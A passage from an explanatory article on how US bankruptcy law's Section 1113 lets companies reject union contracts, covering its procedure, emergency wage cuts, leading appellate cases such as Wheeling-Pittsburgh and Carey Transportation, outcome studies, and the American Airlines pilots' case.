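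Subsection (a) makes Section 1113 the only way to reject a union contract in Chapter 11. It excludes railroads, which Section 1167 covers separately, but includes airlines. For instance, the U.S. bankruptcy court in Minnesota applied Section 1113 when the airline Mesaba asked to reject its contracts with three unions.

### From the filing to the application

The company must make the union a proposal after filing for bankruptcy and before asking the court for permission to reject the contract. An offer made before the filing is not enough, even if the company has already negotiated for months. The proposal goes to the employees' *authorized representative*. The statute does not define this term, but Congressional Research Service's *Rejection of Collective Bargaining Agreements in Chapter 11 Bankruptcies* (2008) explains that it means the union that signed the contract.

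The company must base its proposal on the most complete and reliable information available at the time. It may propose only "necessary" changes, and the proposal must treat the creditors, the company and everyone else it affects "fairly and equitably". Courts have disagreed about what both terms mean.

The company must also give the union the information it needs to evaluate the proposal. Some of this information may be valuable to competitors, so the judge can restrict what the union does with it, as long as the union can still evaluate the proposal.

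From the day of the proposal until the hearing, the company must meet the union at reasonable times and try in good faith to reach agreement, even after it has gone to court. Cosetti and Kirshenbaum favored a non-technical reading of "good faith", under which the judge asks whether the company seriously tried to make a deal. As in *Bildisco*, the two sides need not reach an impasse. Michael Bernstein (2007), a lawyer who had represented bankrupt companies, told a House subcommittee in *Hearing on American Workers in Crisis* that judges usually hear extensive testimony about the number and length of the meetings and the details of each offer and counteroffer. He added that a judge who thinks a deal is still possible may send both sides back to negotiate.

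The statute sets no minimum period for these talks. Century Brass and US Airways, whose cases appear below, each applied for rejection about two months after filing for bankruptcy.

### The hearing and the deadlines

Under subsection (d), the judge must schedule a hearing within 14 days of the company's application, with at least 10 days' notice, and can postpone it by up to seven days. The judge must then rule within 30 days of the start of the hearing. Either period can run longer if the company and the union agree. Otherwise, the process should take no more than 51 days from application to ruling.

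If the judge misses the deadline, the company may change or end any part of the contract until the ruling comes. This is an odd penalty, because it falls on the workers when the judge is late. It also gives the union a strong reason to accept any extension the judge wants, since refusing would let the company act alone sooner. A 2007 bill that the Congressional Research Service analyzed would have removed both the ruling deadline and the company's right to act after a missed deadline, but Congress did not enact the bill.

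Judges have often needed the time. US Airways applied on November 11, 2004, and The Washington Times (2004) reported that the hearing would be on December 2, 21 days later. In the Century Brass case, the hearing began on the fourteenth day but lasted six weeks, and the judge ruled 56 days after the hearing began.

Subsection (d) also allows "all interested parties" to speak at the hearing, but some courts have read this phrase narrowly. The blog post *New York federal court holds that only the union* describes a ruling in the bankruptcy of AMR, the parent of American Airlines, that only the company and the union qualify. The judge reasoned that the proceedings would suffer if every group of employees could speak. The Seventh Circuit had taken the same view in United Airlines' bankruptcy, where it kept out a pension fund's representative.

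### What the judge must find

Under subsection (c), the judge can approve rejection only after making three findings: the company made a proposal that meets the requirements above, the union refused it "without good cause", and the balance of the equities clearly favors rejection. Congress added the word "clearly" to the *Bildisco* test, and Cosetti and Kirshenbaum explained that, because of this word, the contract stays in force if the equities are exactly even.

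Five months after the law passed, a Minnesota bankruptcy judge, Robert Kressel, divided these findings into smaller parts. He remarked in *In re American Provision Co* (1984) that Section 1113 "is not a masterpiece of draftsmanship", and drew nine requirements from it. Many other courts have since adopted his list:

1. The company made the union a proposal to modify the contract. (Procedural)
2. It based the proposal on the most complete and reliable information available at the time. (Procedural)
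3. The proposed changes are necessary to permit the reorganization. (Substantive)
4. The changes treat the creditors, the company and all other affected parties fairly and equitably. (Substantive)
5. The company gave the union the relevant information it needed to evaluate the proposal. (Procedural)
6. The company met with the union at reasonable times between the proposal and the hearing. (Procedural)
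7. It conferred in good faith at those meetings. (Procedural)
8. The union refused the proposal without good cause. (Courts differ)
9. The balance of the equities clearly favors rejection. (Substantive)

The labels mostly follow *In re Century Brass Products, Inc* (1986), in which the Second Circuit treated good cause as a substantive question. The First Circuit, in *United Food v. Almac's, Inc* (1996), grouped it with the procedural steps. Kressel's list also made the meetings one of the things a company must prove, which closed a gap that Hermann and Neff had noticed in the statute.

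The company has to show that each of the nine is more likely true than not. But on three of them, Kressel expected the union to produce some evidence of its own that the information was inadequate, that the company did not bargain in good faith, or that the union had a good reason to refuse. A union that called no witnesses, like Bildisco's, could easily lose on all three.

American Provision failed on both substance and procedure. Only two of its roughly 17 employees worked under the union contract, one of them part-time. The company wanted to cut their wages from $11.50 to $8.00 an hour and give them cheaper health insurance. Kressel calculated that this would save about $1,185 a month, or 2 percent of operating expenses, and could not find that such a small saving was necessary to the reorganization. The contract was also due to expire in eight months. The company had held only one meeting,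 although the union was willing to keep talking, and Kressel thought it had done so just to satisfy the statute.

A company that fails to meet any one of the nine requirements loses. Bernstein listed 20 cases that companies had lost, and in most of them the courts had found the proposed changes unnecessary or unfair. By his descriptions, poor bargaining or missing information was the sole reason for the loss in only three. That count may understate the importance of procedure, because Bernstein also said that companies and unions settle the overwhelming majority of these disputes, and they do so in the required meetings.

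At the end, the judge either approves or refuses rejection of the contract. Subsection (c) does not authorize the judge to write a compromise contract or put the company's last offer into effect, though the Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have imposed that offer after approving rejection.

### Losing on procedure alone

Century Brass, a Connecticut manufacturer, had a much better case than American Provision. When it filed for bankruptcy in March 1985, it expected to lose $7 million over the fiscal year, and its non-union staff had already accepted cuts. Between the filing and its application, it met with the United Automobile Workers at least seven times and gave the union detailed financial information. Its proposal would have changed the active workers' pensions and medical plan, ended health insurance for about 700 retirees, and reduced it for another 500.

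The union refused to discuss the retirees' insurance, saying that it did not represent the retirees and that the company would have to get their consent directly. The bankruptcy judge approved rejection anyway, and a district court agreed.

The Second Circuit reversed in June 1986, eleven months after the bankruptcy judge's ruling. Judge Cardamone wrote that a union can generally represent retirees in these talks, but that this one had a conflict of interest. Century Brass had 650 active union workers and was paying benefits to more than 1,300 retirees and their families, and any cuts the retirees accepted would reduce what the workers had to give up. Because no one had negotiated for the retirees, the company had not made its proposal to a proper representative of everyone the contract covered. The court sent the case back for the bankruptcy judge to appoint a representative for the retirees,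 without deciding whether the cuts were necessary.

This was harsh on Century Brass, which could hardly have chosen the retirees' representative itself. Cardamone acknowledged that appointing one departed somewhat from a literal reading of the statute. But if the union had bargained for the retirees too, its active members could have protected their own pay by giving up the insurance of the retirees, who had no vote on the contract.

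In a recent case, *In re VMR Contractors, Inc* (2025), the company made a simpler mistake. VMR, a construction company in the Chicago area, owed a union pension fund about $190,000 by the fund's count. Its only proposal before going to court was that the fund accept less than prompt payment in full. The fund was separate from the union, which had no legal power to accept on its behalf. Judge Michael Slade found that VMR would probably shut down unless it could reject the contract, but he still denied its request. He added that a second request was "highly likely to be granted" if VMR followed the proper steps. The mistake therefore mainly caused a delay, though many bankrupt companies can't wait long.

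### Emergency cuts

Subsection (e) is for companies that may run out of cash before a judge can rule on rejection, a problem that Justice Brennan's dissent in *Bildisco* did not solve. The subsection lets a judge allow temporary changes to pay, benefits or work rules if they are "essential to the continuation" of the business or would avoid irreparable damage to the estate. The judge must give notice and hold a hearing, scheduled to suit the company's needs. The company does not have to make a proposal, share information or bargain first.

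The standard is stricter, however. Cosetti and Kirshenbaum argued that Congress used "essential" for emergency relief because it wanted the collapse test from *REA Express* to apply, and used the milder "necessary" for permanent changes.

US Airways tried to meet this standard in September 2004. It told the court that $260 million in aircraft payments would fall due in January and February, when few people fly, and would leave it with too little cash to keep operating safely. It asked for a 23 percent pay cut until the end of March. It said it could not wait because if it started saving only in January, it would have to cut that month's wages by about 90 percent.

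US Airways filed its request on September 24, and the judge set a hearing for October 7, according to Jamaica Observer's *US Airways warns of collapse* (2004). On October 15 he allowed a 21 percent wage cut. Butler Eagle's *Airline OK'd to trim wages* reported that he compared the company's finances to "a ticking fiscal time bomb" but set the cut to end on February 15, six weeks earlier than the airline had wanted.

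Temporary cuts can last much longer than that. Almac's, a New England grocery chain, got permission for a 15 percent cut in October 1993. The judge renewed it several times, at 12 and then 9 percent, until September 1994. Almac's negotiated with its union throughout but never applied to reject the contract, so no judge tested its case against the nine requirements.

About 3,000 workers lost at least $9.6 million, or about $3,200 each, and their union filed a claim for the money as a general unsecured debt. It argued that each cut was a partial rejection of the contract and therefore a breach. The First Circuit disagreed. Judge Lynch pointed out that the statute treats "interim changes" and "rejection" as different things, and that a contract can be rejected only as a whole. She thought Congress could reasonably have seen this as a trade in which workers keep an enforceable contract after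 the filing but bear the loss if there is an emergency. That reasoning is fair enough for a cut of a few weeks but less convincing for one that lasts almost a year. However, the union had not appealed the orders allowing the cuts, so the court had to accept that the emergency had lasted that long. The union also did not argue on appeal that the lost pay was an administrative expense, which left that question open.

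### An example with dates

Suppose a foundry has 500 union workers who earn $25 an hour and work 2,000 hours a year, so each dollar of hourly pay costs it $1 million a year. The foundry is losing $7 million a year. Its managers and office staff have given up $1 million, and its lenders have agreed to reduce its interest by $2 million. That leaves a loss of $4 million, so the foundry wants to cut union pay to $21 an hour.

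| Date | Step | What each side must produce |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | The foundry files under Chapter 11 | The foundry keeps paying $25 an hour |
| March 12 | Emergency hearing | The foundry shows that it will miss payroll in April; the union can challenge the forecast. The judge allows a cut of $2.50 an hour for 12 weeks from March 16 |
| March 23 | Proposal of $21 an hour | The foundry hands over its accounts, forecasts and order book, and shows what others have given up |
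| March 23 to May 4 | Meetings | The union offers a $3 cut and new shift schedules that would save another $1 million; the foundry has to consider the offer seriously |
| April 20 | Application to reject the contract | The foundry asks the court for permission; notice of the hearing must go out by April 24 |
| May 4 | Last day for the hearing to start, unless the judge postpones it | The foundry has to prove all nine points; the union gives evidence on information, good faith and its reasons for refusing |
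| June 3 | Deadline for the ruling, if the hearing started on May 4 | If there is no ruling or agreed extension, the foundry can change the contract on its own from June 4 |

The foundry's figures look reasonable, but its application could still fail. Suppose it made its forecast in December and then won a new customer in February, worth $2 million a year in profit. Its proposal would not reflect the best information available in March, and the real gap would be $2 million, or $2 an hour. Or suppose it withheld its order book from the union because it feared competitors would see it, when it could have asked the judge for a protective order. The union could then say it could not check the forecast.

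The union's counteroffer is the greatest danger to the foundry because it would save $4 million, exactly what the foundry says it needs. If the foundry ignores the offer, the judge may well find that it did not bargain in good faith. If it responds but has no good answer, the judge may decide that the union had good cause to refuse $21.

If the judge denies the foundry's application on June 3, the emergency cut still runs until June 7. By then each full-time worker has lost $1,200, and under the *Almac's* ruling they could not recover it as damages for a rejected contract. On June 8 the wage returns to $25, and the foundry must make a better proposal before it can apply again.

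## What counts as a "necessary" change: the Wheeling-Pittsburgh steel case and its critics

Unlike the foundry in the example, real companies can seldom say exactly how much they need to save, because the figure depends on forecasts and on what a court thinks "necessary" means. The Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to interpret the word, in a 1986 case about Wheeling-Pittsburgh, then the seventh-largest steelmaker in the United States.

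### From $25 to $15.20 an hour

In the late 1970s Wheeling-Pittsburgh began borrowing heavily to modernize its mills. Its long-term debt rose from $170 million to $527 million in the five years to late 1984. A recession hit the steel industry in 1982, and the company lost money that year and in the next two. In early 1982 an hour of union labor cost it about $25 on average, including wages, benefits, pensions and payroll taxes.

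Its union, the United Steelworkers, made three concessions before the bankruptcy. In April 1982 it gave up $1.65 an hour in return for preferred stock. That December it agreed to a new contract, running to July 1986, that cut the hourly labor cost to as little as $18.60, then raised it back to $25 in stages, and gave workers a share of any profits. The cost had reached $21.40 by the end of 1984, when the company asked the union to cancel the remaining increases. After its own accountants confirmed that the company was in financial trouble, the union postponed the increases indefinitely. When the company asked for a fourth concession in January 1985, the union refused to make any more until the lenders, who had made none, did so too.

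By March the two sides were close on pay. The company proposed about $19 an hour for three years, with stock in return, and the union offered $19.50 for one year and $20 for a second. The talks failed over collateral. The lenders wanted the company to pledge about $300 million in inventory and unpaid customer bills to secure their old loans. The union saw those assets as a "life preserver" for the company and its jobs. The company filed under Chapter 11 on April 16. *Wheeling-Pittsburgh to File for Chapter 11* (Associated Press, 1985) reported that the board had acted after failing to win concessions from creditors owed $500 million, but a company statement blamed the union.

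On May 9 the company made the proposal that Section 1113 requires. It offered to pay at most $15.20 an hour for five years, 29 percent less than its current cost and almost $4 less than it had proposed in March. It also wanted to end profit sharing and cost-of-living raises. Its new forecasts were much more pessimistic than those of two months earlier. The union's advisers asked for more financial information and got some of it, but on May 24 the company said it would provide nothing further. A week later it asked the bankruptcy court for permission to reject the contract. Judge Warren Bentz granted it on July 17, in *In re Wheeling-Pittsburgh Steel Corporation* (1985).

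The company then imposed a rate of $17.50, $2.30 more than the rate Bentz had just found necessary. The workers went on strike on July 21 and stayed out for 12 weeks. The settlement set the cost at $18.00 an hour, with a bonus that would rise with the price of the company's steel. It also let the union nominate a director.

| Date | Average labor cost per hour | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
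| Early 1982 | $25.00 | The 1980 contract |
| Low point after December 1982 | $18.60 | The new contract |
| March 1985 | About $19.00 | The company's proposal before bankruptcy |
| March 1985 | $19.50, then $20.00 | The union's counteroffer |
| April 1985 | $21.40 | The rate in force at the filing |
| May 1985 | $15.20 for five years | The company's proposal in bankruptcy |
| July 1985 | $17.50 | The rate imposed after rejection |
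| October 1985 | $18.00 | The settlement |

The union kept its appeal going even though almost everything in dispute was now settled. Plant guards had worked through the strike, as the old contract required, and the company had paid them at the $17.50 rate, which came to about $146,000 less than they would have earned at the old rate. If the union won its appeal, the company would owe the guards that money as an administrative expense. The company's main bank creditors at first called the claim a contrivance, since the settlement covered some $360 million in pay and benefits. The union admitted that it also wanted a precedent. The Third Circuit decided that the $146,000 claim was enough to keep the case from being moot, and it ruled for the union ten months after the rejection. The workers who had gone on strike got nothing from the ruling, because the settlement let the union claim back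 pay only for people who had worked during the strike.

### The Third Circuit's strict reading

Judge Sloviter, who wrote the opinion, considered both how necessary a change must be and what it must be necessary for. On the first question, she held that "necessary" means "essential", the word Congress used for emergency cuts, so a company may propose only changes that its financial condition forces on it. She relied on remarks by the law's sponsors that the final text was close to Senator Packwood's version, which used the word "minimum". She also reasoned that if a company could reject a union contract just because lower costs were desirable, the contract would have hardly more protection than an ordinary commercial one.

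Sloviter thought Congress had mainly wanted the changes to prevent liquidation. Bentz had instead asked what the company needed for a "successful" reorganization, which she took to mean its long-term economic health. She thought he was still applying something like the *Bildisco* standard, which Congress had replaced.

Sloviter read "necessary" strictly, but her reading did not require a company to pay full wages for as long as it had money. The union had argued that no cut was necessary because Wheeling-Pittsburgh could afford the contract for its last 13 months. Sloviter answered that the company had the cash only because the bankruptcy was holding off its creditors. In her view, Congress could not have meant judges to make creditors wait and then treat the money withheld from them as proof that workers did not have to give up anything. She also noted that the union did not seem to dispute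 that the company would need drastically lower labor costs if the worst forecast came true.

The company lost because it proposed a five-year contract based on worst-case assumptions, with no *snap-back*, a clause that restores pay or benefits if the company does better than it forecast. Five years was longer than usual in the steel industry, and the company's own negotiator admitted that he had tried and failed to get a contract that long in ordinary bargaining. The union said that each of its earlier concessions had come with stock or a share of profits. The company had offered stock in its March proposal and gave no credible reason for offering nothing similar in May.

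A snap-back matters to necessity because a company never knows in advance how large a wage cut it will need. Suppose a steelmaker can survive only by paying $15 an hour if steel prices fall, but could manage at $19 if they hold steady. A flat rate of $15 for five years is necessary only if prices fall. If they hold steady, each worker gives up $4 an hour that the company didn't need. A snap-back that raised the rate to $19 in that case would spare workers the unnecessary cut and protect the company just as well if prices fell.

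Bentz had considered the missing snap-back only in deciding whether the proposal was fair. He pointed out that the workers' pay would not fall below $15.20 if the company did worse than expected, which gave them stability. Sloviter replied that the forecast already assumed the worst, and that the workers had not asked for stability at a rate they considered too low. An investment banker testified for the union that in the reorganizations he knew, spare cash went to creditors. The bank creditors argued that the workers would share in a recovery anyway, through their claim for 13 months of lost pay. Sloviter did not accept an unsecured claim as a substitute for a snap-back, which is meant for the possibility that some of the concessions turn out to be unnecessary.

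The court sent the case back for Bentz to apply the stricter standard. It also told him to reconsider whether three weeks of talks had been enough. He had excused the hurry by citing an emergency, although the company had never applied for emergency relief.

The union had already won something like a snap-back by striking, since the October settlement tied a bonus to steel prices. Three years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Reorganization Hinges on Labor Contract* reported that the company was still in bankruptcy, with about $414 million in cash, most of which would go to creditors once the court confirmed a plan. That does not show that the worst-case forecast was unreasonable in 1985, because the company had stopped paying its old debts and the federal pension insurer had taken over its pension plan. But the banker seems to have been right that the spare cash would go to creditors.

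### The Second Circuit's answer

The Second Circuit's *Truck Drivers Local 807 v. Carey Transportation Inc* (1987) read "necessary" more loosely. Carey ran buses between New York City and Kennedy and LaGuardia airports. It lost $750,000 in its 1983 fiscal year, $1.5 million in 1984 and $2.5 million in 1985. The day after filing for bankruptcy in April 1985, it proposed changes to its contracts with Local 807 of the Teamsters that would save $1.8 million a year for three years. The changes included cutting wages by $1 an hour for longer-serving drivers and health and pension contributions by about $1.50 an hour.

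Carey first expected to lose about $950,000 in the coming year, but soon lowered the estimate to $746,000. It was asking for more than twice the revised estimate, and said it needed the rest to update its buses and facilities and to offer its creditors a workable plan. During the court hearing, the union offered changes worth $776,000 a year, which would have been enough if "necessary" meant only what the company needed to break even. The bankruptcy judge, Burton Lifland, nevertheless approved rejection. The Second Circuit upheld his decision, holding that the changes must be necessary but need not be "absolutely minimal", and that they must enable the company to complete its reorganization successfully.

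Besides noting that Congress had dropped the word "minimum", the court made two main arguments. The first was based on section 1113's requirement that the company negotiate in good faith over its proposal. If the opening proposal has to be the bare minimum, the company has nothing to concede, and any concession it makes anyway shows that the proposal was not the minimum.

The difficulty is real, but the court overstated it. A company can hold to the total it needs and still bargain over how to reach it, for example by accepting a smaller wage cut in exchange for fewer paid holidays. The Second Circuit itself recommended this kind of bargaining a year later. The two sides can also negotiate how long the cuts will last and whether to include a snap-back. Changing an offer need not count against the company either. Cameron (1994), in *How "Necessary" Became the Mother of Rejection*, pointed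 out that a judge can consider any proposal the company makes before the hearing, so a company that has reduced its demands can rely on its latest one. The court's argument still has some force as a matter of tactics, because unions expect an opening offer to leave room for negotiation, and a company that opens at its true minimum may end up with less than it needs.

The other argument was that a reorganization has to last. Judges normally allow emergency cuts only until they can rule on rejection, so they can limit those cuts to what the company needs to survive. But a judge may confirm a final plan only if neither liquidation nor another reorganization is likely to follow. The Second Circuit concluded that a judge cannot decide what is necessary to a reorganization without estimating what the company will need to be healthy in the long run. It cited another bankruptcy judge, Prudence Abram,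 who had written that a company can live on water for a short time but eventually needs food.

This argument is stronger. Section 1113 refers to changes necessary "to permit the reorganization", and a company has not reorganized if no court can confirm its plan. If Carey's buses needed replacing, a contract that only let it break even would not pay for new ones. But this shows only that Carey needed the money, and its lenders or parent company might have supplied more of it. The argument also sets no clear limit on what counts as necessary, since almost any saving improves a company's long-term prospects.

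A longer view also makes a snap-back more useful, because longer-range forecasts are more likely to be wrong. The Second Circuit did not decide whether Carey's three-year proposal should have included a snap-back, because the union had not raised the point in the lower courts. A later union could still use the Third Circuit's reasoning in the Second Circuit if it raised the point in time.

The two courts also differed on how closely an appeals court should review the bankruptcy judge's decision. The Third Circuit treated necessity as partly a question of law, which it could decide for itself. In the Second Circuit, if the bankruptcy judge has read the statute correctly, the judge's conclusion on necessity generally stands unless it is clearly wrong. For a union that has lost before the bankruptcy judge, this difference may matter as much as how the court defines "necessary". Under the Second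 Circuit's approach, Bentz's finding that $15.20 was necessary might well have stood.

### Who should share the cuts

Even necessary changes must treat everyone "fairly and equitably". Representative Morrison had told the House that workers should bear only their fair share of the sacrifices. Those shares are hard to measure. The union's witnesses in the steel case put the workers' losses at close to $600 million over five years. The creditors expected to lose about $250 million and to wait up to ten years for another $250 million. Some commentators had suggested comparing sacrifices in dollars or percentages, but the Third Circuit was not sure that lost interest and lost wages could be compared that way.

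Judges can more easily compare one group of employees with another. Carey's union complained that managers had taken no pay cut. The Second Circuit held that they did not have to, because Carey had cut its managers from 24 to 15 and its non-union supervisors from 15 to 12, and those who remained did more work without a matching raise. Carey's union labor cost about 60 percent more than the industry average, while a witness described its managers' pay as "barely competitive". The court also counted savings of about $144,000 a year from an earlier deal with the mechanics' union and interest-free loans from the parent company. Under this approach, a union that has won unusually good pay should expect to bear most of the cuts.

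### When a union may refuse

The judge must also find that the union refused the company's proposal "without good cause". Lifland reasoned, roughly, that a union could never have a good reason to refuse a proposal that is necessary and fair. The Second Circuit accepted his reasoning in *Carey* because the union had taken little part in the talks. Nearly all its members had formed a separate committee that boycotted most of the talks. The union's $776,000 offer did not help, because it was almost the same as a package that the members had rejected by 82 votes to 7 before the bankruptcy. The court left open the possibility that a union could justify its refusal by making an equally effective offer.

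The Second Circuit's *In re Royal Composing Room, Inc.* (1988) shows how much a union risks by refusing to negotiate. Royal set type for advertisements in New York. Computers had replaced linotype machines, and most of Royal's competitors had no union. Its gross receipts fell from $7.8 million in 1976 to $5.9 million in 1985. The union contract required Royal to lay off its newest workers first, but its most senior workers had trained on the obsolete machines. Royal filed for bankruptcy in March 1986 and asked the union to give up this seniority rule, called "priority", along with other concessions. The union's president was willing to accept whatever wage cut would keep the company in business, but the union would not negotiate until Royal dropped its demand on priority.

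After Judge Abram approved rejection, the union argued on appeal that Royal's proposal contained an unnecessary change, because the company had no need to abolish priority. The majority replied that a union that refuses to bargain cannot later attack one part of the package. It looked instead at the total saving, about $4 million over four years, which was less than Royal expected to lose under the old contract. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, a union could sit out the talks and then defeat almost any proposal by naming some other change that would have saved as much. The majority thought that a union offering a compromise that preserved the savings would probably have good cause to refuse the company's version.

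In dissent, Chief Judge Wilfred Feinberg imagined a company that needs to save $200,000 a year and proposes to cut the pay of each of its 100 union workers by $2,000. It also proposes to end seniority in layoffs and to stop deducting union dues from paychecks, neither of which saves any money. The union refuses to negotiate until the company drops those two demands. Under the majority's rule, the union can no longer contest those demands, and the company can reject the contract even though two of its three changes are unnecessary.

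The majority answered that a union can defeat a demand by showing that the company made it in bad faith to block an agreement. As Feinberg pointed out, though, a company may honestly but wrongly believe that a change is necessary. Under his modest alternative, a union would have to identify the changes it opposed and briefly explain why, and the company would then have to justify those changes. This would address the majority's worry that a union could obstruct by staying silent, and it fits better with a statute that allows a company to propose only necessary changes.

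The Tenth Circuit faced a similar union in *Mile Hi Metal* (1990). According to Cameron, it adopted the Second Circuit's definition of "necessary". It also thought that "some adverse consequence should befall an intransigent party", but did not decide what. It suggested that judges could consider a union's refusal to talk when weighing good cause and the balance of the equities. A judge who did this could still require the company to justify each change, which would meet part of Feinberg's objection. The court sent the case back five years after a bankruptcy judge had first approved rejection of the union contract.

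### The balance of the equities

Finally, the balance of the equities must clearly favor rejection. In *Carey*, the Second Circuit drew six considerations from *Bildisco* and other earlier cases. Besides the risk of liquidation and the creditors' losses, they were:

- how likely a strike is if the company rejects the contract, and how much harm it would cause
- what claims the workers could make for breach of contract
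- how well each party could absorb the costs, given the number of workers under the contract and how their pay compares with others in the industry
- whether each side has acted in good faith

As in *Bildisco*, judges may weigh hardship only as it bears on the success of the reorganization. When a company is close to failing, this limit usually favors rejection. In 1992 Maxwell Newspapers, the company behind the New York *Daily News*, asked to reject its contract with the same typographers' union that had fought Royal. The contract covered 167 of the paper's 1,850 employees. In a passage Cameron quotes, Judge Tina Brozman wrote that without rejection the paper would very likely close soon and everyone there would lose their jobs. She had given the two sides a chance to settle midway through the trial and again over the weekend after it ended. When they remained deadlocked, she approved rejection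 "with sorrow". Two higher courts upheld the relevant part of her ruling.

Brozman could hardly have done otherwise if her forecast was right. A judge who refuses rejection may be responsible for closing the company, while allowing it gives the workers a chance of keeping their jobs at lower pay. A threatened strike is one of the few considerations that can weigh heavily against rejection. Royal told Abram that it would close if it could not reject the contract. The union told her that its members would probably strike if Royal did reject it, which might also close the company, but she allowed rejection. A union whose members could easily be replaced cannot make this argument, so the balancing gives the least help to the workers with the least bargaining power.

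### Counting the outcomes

To see how often companies win, Cameron collected all the bankruptcy court decisions reported in the first nine years of Section 1113. In 38 of them, a company had asked to reject a union contract. Judges approved 22 requests, refused 15 and did not rule on one. He and his assistants also rated how much each of the nine requirements mattered in the judges' reasoning, on a scale from one to five. Necessity had the highest average, at 4.5, followed by fairness at 4.0. The procedural requirements averaged 2.8.

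Cameron compared these results with 54 decisions from 1975 to 1984, before the law took effect. The approval rate fell from 67 to 58 percent, which he considered a substantial improvement. With so few decisions, however, chance could easily explain a drop of nine percentage points. In at least 12 of the later approvals, the union had resisted bargaining, offered no evidence against the company's case, or not opposed the request. Reported decisions also leave out the many disputes that end in settlement.

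Dawson (2010), in *Collective Bargaining Agreements in Corporate Reorganizations*, started from the companies instead of the published decisions. He wanted to know whether the split between the Second and Third Circuits made any difference in practice, and he studied large Chapter 11 cases from 2001 to 2007. Hisashi Ikeda, a Japanese labor-law scholar, gave the main figures in a review, 池田 (2012), in *会社更生手続における労働協約*. Of 136 companies with union workers, only 30, or 22 percent, applied to reject a contract. Those 30 companies applied to reject 103 contracts:

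| Outcome | Contracts |
|---|---|
| The company and the union settled | 62 |
| The case became a liquidation, where Section 1113 does not apply | 9 |
| The judge ruled on the application | 32 |
| Total | 103 |

The companies won permission to reject all 32 contracts on which a judge ruled. One company, in the Second Circuit, where the test is looser, succeeded only on its second attempt. Dawson had reasoned that judges in the Second Circuit would approve more rejections if the definition of "necessary" mattered. He concluded that the definition was irrelevant to the result. As Ikeda summarizes Dawson's explanation, a judge who approves rejection helps the company reorganize and reduces the risk of a liquidation in which every worker loses a job. Without a clear definition of "necessary", the judge has little reason to refuse.

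This is good evidence that unions at large companies could expect to lose in those years if they let a judge decide. It also supports James White's 1984 prediction that judges would approve rejection almost regardless of the test. But 32 contracts is a small sample, and the sample is effectively smaller if one judge ruled on several contracts with the same company. Even if every ruling was independent, 32 approvals in a row would be consistent with judges refusing as many as 9 percent of such requests in the long run.

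The sample covers only large companies, and some small ones still lose. VMR Contractors lost on procedure in 2025. Michael Bernstein's 2007 list of 20 defeats for companies also shows that judges have not always approved companies' requests, although some of those cases date from the 1980s. Ikeda thought the study was worth reading but found its choice of data and methods somewhat one-sided.

A more serious limitation is that counting rejections does not measure how much the workers lost. Suppose a company in the Third Circuit, knowing about the steel case, asks to pay $18 an hour with a snap-back, while a similar company in the Second Circuit asks to pay $15 without one. If judges approve both requests, the count is the same for both courts, even though the strict test has saved the first group of workers at least $3 an hour. The test could also have affected the 62 settlements and the deals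 at the 106 companies that never applied.

Dawson did find one large difference between the circuits. In the Second Circuit, 85 percent of applications ended in a settlement, compared with 15 percent in the Third. He suspected that the legal test had influenced how unions bargained. Unions in the Third Circuit may have held out because they thought the strict test would protect them, and then lost in court. If so, the ruling the Steelworkers won in the dispute over $146,000 in guards' pay may have led later unions to turn down deals they should have taken. But a few companies with many contracts each could also explain much of the gap. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would have to compare what the companies offered before the hearing with what the workers were paid after it.

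## How the test worked for airlines

A rough version of that comparison is possible for the American Airlines bankruptcy, because the company's demands, two court rulings and the pilots' final contract are public.

### Why American wanted new contracts

American Airlines was the largest passenger airline in the world in 2000, but by 2012 it was fourth in the United States. *In re AMR Corporation*, a decision of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, says the airline had lost more than $10 billion since 2001. It lost $1.06 billion in 2011, when all the other *network carriers* (the older airlines that route passengers through hubs) made a profit.

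American had higher labor costs than its main rivals partly because it had stayed out of bankruptcy. In 2003 it avoided filing by persuading its employees to give up $1.8 billion a year. Those rivals then went through Chapter 11 and cut their labor costs further. By the time American filed, on November 29, 2011, it was spending about 24 percent more on labor than the average network carrier for each seat it flew one mile, and 79 percent more than the low-cost airlines. Its executives admitted they had put off the problem for years, hoping rivals' wages would catch up.

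On February 1, 2012, American gave its three unions a six-year business plan and asked every group of employees for a 20 percent cut in labor costs. The cuts totaled $1.25 billion a year, including $370 million from the pilots. American wanted most of the pilots' share to come from benefits, work rules and longer flying hours rather than lower rates of pay. It first proposed to terminate its pension plans, but in March it offered to freeze them instead, so that employees would keep what they had already earned. On March 27, it applied to reject the contracts.

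### The three-week trial

Judge Sean Lane heard three weeks of testimony between April 23 and May 25. American submitted more than 500 exhibits and written statements from 22 witnesses. The Allied Pilots Association, the pilots' union, called six witnesses.

American's main evidence that the cuts were necessary was its business plan, which its consultants at McKinsey had helped prepare and its bankers at Rothschild had tested. The plan set annual profit targets, and higher targets meant asking more of workers. The union argued that the targets were too high. Lane found them "aggressive but not unreasonable" because they were in line with analysts' forecasts for other airlines and lower, on average, than the targets American's rivals had set in their own bankruptcies.

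Those rivals had missed their targets. Lane thought this showed that American was wise to aim lower, but it could also mean that bankrupt airlines tend to promise investors more than they can earn, and ask their workers for deeper cuts as a result. The union was in a weak position to argue this because its lawyer had conceded that the existing pilot costs were unsustainable, and none of the unions had produced an alternative plan for American as an independent airline.

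The pilots wanted American to merge with US Airways, which had already agreed on terms with all three unions. The pilots' terms would have saved $240 million a year, $130 million less than American was demanding. Lane refused to make American explore a merger first, because the two airlines had not begun merger talks, the unions' terms were conditional, and Section 1113 does not require a company to wait for a better deal.

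The union had also made its own offer to American, worth $260 million to $270 million a year. Lane had already accepted that the company needed $370 million, so he held that an offer at least $100 million short did not give the union good cause to refuse American's proposal. A union in this position has to win the argument about how much the company needs, because if it loses that argument, it is unlikely to win on good cause.

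American's other main evidence was its rivals' contracts. Lane went through the proposal item by item and compared many of the changes with what other network carriers could already do. The four items below were among the most contested.

| Item | Old pilot contract | American's proposal | Comparison | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled flying per month | At most 78 hours | An average of up to 87 hours | Average of 82 at Delta; limits of 85 to 95 at US Airways | Accepted |
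| Jets that regional partners may fly | 50 seats, with 47 larger jets allowed | Up to 88 seats | 70 seats at United, 76 at Delta, 80 to 90 at US Airways | Accepted |
| Codesharing | Two US partners, with limits | Any market, at American's discretion | No network carrier had unlimited rights | Refused |
| Furloughs | Up to 2,000 pilots | No limit | The business plan called for 400 | Refused |

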